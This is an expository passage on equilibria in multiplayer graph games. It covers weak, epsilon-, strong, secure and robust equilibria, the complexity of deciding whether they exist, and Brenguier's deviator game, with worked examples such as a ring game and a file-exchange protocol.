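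3. Player 1 now refuses to exit to p, so player 2 can keep the token moving forever. The requirement at y rises to 2.
4. No play gives both players 2, so both requirements become +∞.

The game does have a Nash equilibrium from x, in which player 1 exits at once and player 2 plans never to exit. This plan is not credible, because if the token reached y, player 2 would rather exit to q than return it to x and end up with 0.

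If we only ask that no player gain by a finite number of departures after any history, we get a *weak subgame-perfect equilibrium*. In this game, player 1 never exits and player 2 always does. Player 2 could gain only by staying forever. Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, describes these equilibria with a simpler function. For a vertex v of player i,

wnego(λ)(v) = max over edges from v to w of [ inf over λ-consistent plays π from w of fᵢ(vπ) ].

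For a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, we consider one departure at a time, followed by the worst consistent play. The requirement at a in the ring then stays at 1, so plays that end in s are acceptable again. The profile (s, c, a), which passed the one-shot test earlier, produces one of these plays and is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Tolerating small gains also restores existence. In an *ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. Brice's thesis proves that every mean-payoff game has a smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists. In the game with exits p and q, this smallest ε is 1. Player 2 can gain exactly 1 by deviating from the weak equilibrium, and any profitable deviation gains at least 1 because all the payoffs are whole numbers.

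*Rational verification* checks whether a given strategy for Leader does well against every rational response of the other players. If no response is subgame-perfect, the strategy passes trivially, however bad it is. Brice therefore proposes checking the strategy against all ε-subgame-perfect responses for the smallest possible ε.

### How hard are subgame-perfect equilibria to find?

In mean-payoff games, applying the negotiation function repeatedly may never reach a fixed point. Brice and colleagues prove that the function is piecewise linear, so an algorithm can instead write it down completely and solve for its least fixed point. They compute the function's values using two-player games, which the journal version, *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (2022), calls negotiation games.

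The first algorithm took doubly exponential time. *The Complexity of SPEs in Mean-payoff Games* (2022), by the same three researchers, shows that the constrained existence problem is NP-complete. The algorithm guesses a requirement, checks that it is a fixed point, and looks for a consistent play within the payoff bounds. Any fixed point will do, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute the least one. The difficult part of the proof is showing that some suitable fixed point is short enough to write down. The same method settled the problem's complexity for parity games, where the best earlier algorithm took exponential time.

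The next table compares the constrained existence problem for the two kinds of equilibrium:

| Payoff or preference | Nash | Subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, mean-payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Number of moves to a target | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Finitely many categories of plays, defined by automata | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with a fixed number of categories per player | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
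| Discounted sum | At least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem | At least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem |
| Energy | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The second row comes from Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2019), in *The Complexity of Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Quantitative Reachability Games*. They label the vertices with deadlines for reaching the targets and tighten the deadlines until they stop changing, which amounts to applying the negotiation function. Here the process always ends, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists. Requiring credibility makes the problem harder because a player's remaining goal depends on whether they have already reached their target, and the algorithm may have to consider every combination of players who have.

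Bruyère and colleagues proved the results about automata in September 2026. Each player sorts plays into finitely many categories, and an automaton recognises each category. To decide whether a suitable subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, they set up a game between Prover and Challenger. Prover announces a category for each player and then builds the play one vertex at a time. Challenger accepts each move or deviates from it on behalf of the player who owns the vertex. After a deviation, Prover announces new categories, and the deviating player's new category must not be better for that player than those announced before.

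If the departures stop, the play has to match the last announcement. If one player alone keeps departing forever, Prover loses if that player ends up with a category they prefer to the announced ones. If several players keep departing forever, Prover wins, because no single player's deviation could have produced the play. The earlier method for general automatic preferences needed two Provers, but one is enough here because Prover has to announce a result before Challenger departs and cannot change the original play afterwards. The problem remains EXPTIME-complete with only two players, and also with only three categories per player.

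### Groups that deviate together

Subgame perfection removes (s, c, u) but keeps (b, t, u), although all three players prefer circling. Players 2 and 3 would have to change their strategies together to make the play circle, and subgame perfection only covers deviations by one player at a time. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players has a collectively profitable deviation while the other players keep their strategies.

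Brice points out that the literature does not agree on what "collectively profitable" means. One reading requires only that some member of the group gain, while the other also requires that no member lose. Refusing to sign in the two-signatures game is not a strong equilibrium under either reading, since both players would gain by signing together. In the ring, circling is the only strong equilibrium under either reading, because all three players would gain by switching to it from any other play.

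The two readings give different answers if circling gives each player a payoff of only 1.5. Player 2 could then move to t, lowering their own payoff to 1 but raising player 1's to 2. Under the first reading, this is a profitable deviation for the group of players 1 and 2. Under the second, it is not, and circling is still a strong equilibrium, because any player who takes an exit lowers their own payoff.

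Under the first reading, this version of the ring has no strong equilibrium from a at all. Besides circling, the only plays that a Nash equilibrium can produce are those that end in s and the play a b t t t …, and groups of two can upset them:

- If the play ends in s, players 1 and 3 can stay on the ring. Player 1 then gets 2 if player 2 moves to t, and 1.5 otherwise, instead of 1.
- If the play is a b t t t …, players 2 and 3 can keep returning the token to a. Each of them then gets 2 if player 1 leaves for s, and 1.5 otherwise, instead of 1 and 0.

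The first reading makes sense if one person controls several players, or if members of the group can compensate each other. It is too strict for independent players, who have no reason to sacrifice for others.

### Deviations that only do harm

A Nash equilibrium rules out only deviations that benefit the player who deviates, so a player may still deviate if she is indifferent. Suppose Adélaïde and Barthélémy agree to exchange files, and each player's only objective is to avoid sending a file without getting one back. A profile in which both send their files is a Nash equilibrium, but it gives Barthélémy little protection, because once he has sent his file, Adélaïde can keep hers without being any worse off.

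A *secure equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which no player can harm another without also harming themselves. Both equilibria of the two-signatures game are secure. If both players plan to sign, a player who refuses harms both of them, and if neither plans to sign, neither can be made worse off.

*Strong secure equilibria* extend this protection to deviations by groups. A group's deviation is *harmful* if every member gets at least as much as before and somebody outside the group gets less. A profile is a strong secure equilibrium if no group has a harmful deviation. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) introduces the concept for exchange protocols whose participants may be malicious but still look after their own interests.

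In an example from Brice's thesis, Adélaïde, Barthélémy and Capucine exchange items forever, taking turns as the intermediary for the other two. Adélaïde could cheat Barthélémy with Capucine's help, but Barthélémy would then stop all exchanges with both of them. Capucine would lose future exchanges without having gained anything, so this threat protects Barthélémy without a trusted third party.

The definition can also describe players with other motives. For example, a player who wins whatever happens may join any attack because they cannot be harmed, while a player who loses whenever anyone else does will never join one.

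Read literally, however, the definition of a strong secure equilibrium does not prevent a group from gaining without harming anyone. Refusing to sign is therefore a strong secure equilibrium of the two-signatures game, even though both players would gain if they both signed. This does not matter in the intended application, where the protocol is supposed to make every participant win. Nobody can then gain by deviating, so the only remaining risk is that a deviation harms someone else.

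### Players who break down

All these definitions assume that players avoid harming themselves, which a faulty device may not do. Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, adds a guarantee against faults. For a group C of players, the two conditions are

- *resilience*: fᵢ(⟨σ₋C, τC⟩) ≤ fᵢ(⟨σ⟩) for every player i in C and every joint strategy τC of the group;
- *immunity*: fⱼ(⟨σ₋C, τC⟩) ≥ fⱼ(⟨σ⟩) − r for every player j outside C and every such τC.

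Here σ₋C contains the strategies of the players outside the group. A profile is *(k, t, r)-robust* if it is resilient against every group of k players and immune to every group of t players. Nash equilibria are the case k = 1 and t = 0. Resilience uses the first reading of a profitable deviation, since no member may gain. Brenguier's reason is that one person may control both a laptop and a phone on the same network.

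Brenguier's example is a server that sends files to two clients and keeps their connections in a table with two slots. Under one design, the server returns to the first slot after each file, so a client can reconnect at once and keep the other waiting forever. Under another, a client can open a second connection, and this may overwrite the other client's slot. The most promising design checks both slots in turn and refuses a second connection from the same client.

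In the ring, (b, c, a) is resilient against every group because nobody can get more than 3. But if player 3 breaks down and moves to u, the other two get 0, so the profile is immune to a single fault only if r is at least 3. Punishments can make this problem worse. Under (s, c, u), if player 1 moves to b by mistake, the others carry out their threat, and player 2's payoff falls from 2 to 0. A Nash equilibrium allows this because its threats only have to hurt the player who deviated, but they may hurt others too.

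### The deviator game

For Nash equilibria, we needed only one coalition game per player. When groups can deviate, the other players need one plan that works against every possible group, so solving a separate game for each group is not enough. After the first departure, they do not know who else will join in, and a punishment may depend on someone who does. In (s, c, u), for example, player 3 is supposed to punish player 1 by moving from c to u, but if the two deviate together, player 3 returns the token to a instead.

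Brenguier replaces the separate games with a single *deviator game* between Eve and Adam. Each position consists of a vertex and the set D of players who have deviated so far, which is empty at the start. Eve proposes a move. Adam accepts it or makes a different one, in which case the player responsible for the change joins D. D can only grow, unlike the set of possible culprits in the suspect game, which can only shrink. Brenguier assumes that every player sees all the actions, so it is always clear who deviated.

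Suppose Eve wants to show that a b t t t … is the outcome of an equilibrium that is resilient against groups of two. With the original payoffs, Adam can refute this as follows:

| Vertex | D before the move | Eve proposes | Adam moves to | D after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Empty | b | b | Empty |
| b | Empty | t | c | 2 |
| c | 2 | u | a | 2, 3 |
| a | 2, 3 | b | b | 2, 3 |

If Adam continues like this, the token circles forever, and players 2 and 3 get 3 each instead of 1 and 0. If Eve proposes s on the second visit to a, Adam accepts, and players 2 and 3 get 2 each. Adam wins in both cases. If only deviations by a single player counted, Eve would win, because D contains two players.

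Other kinds of equilibrium require changing only the winning condition. For strong secure equilibria, Brice lets the challenger win if every player in D gets at least the planned payoff and some other player gets less. If D is empty, the play must give the planned payoffs. One two-player game thus covers all groups, but with n players it may have |V| · 2ⁿ positions, before counting Adam's choices separately.

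The set D can grow at most n times, so an algorithm can work through the game one D at a time and reuse its memory instead of storing all the positions. For non-random strategies, Brenguier proves that deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete in mean-payoff games, even when players move simultaneously. Brice proves that the constrained problem for strong secure equilibria is PSPACE-complete with parity objectives. This problem becomes EXPTIME-complete if a separate parity automaton defines each player's objective.
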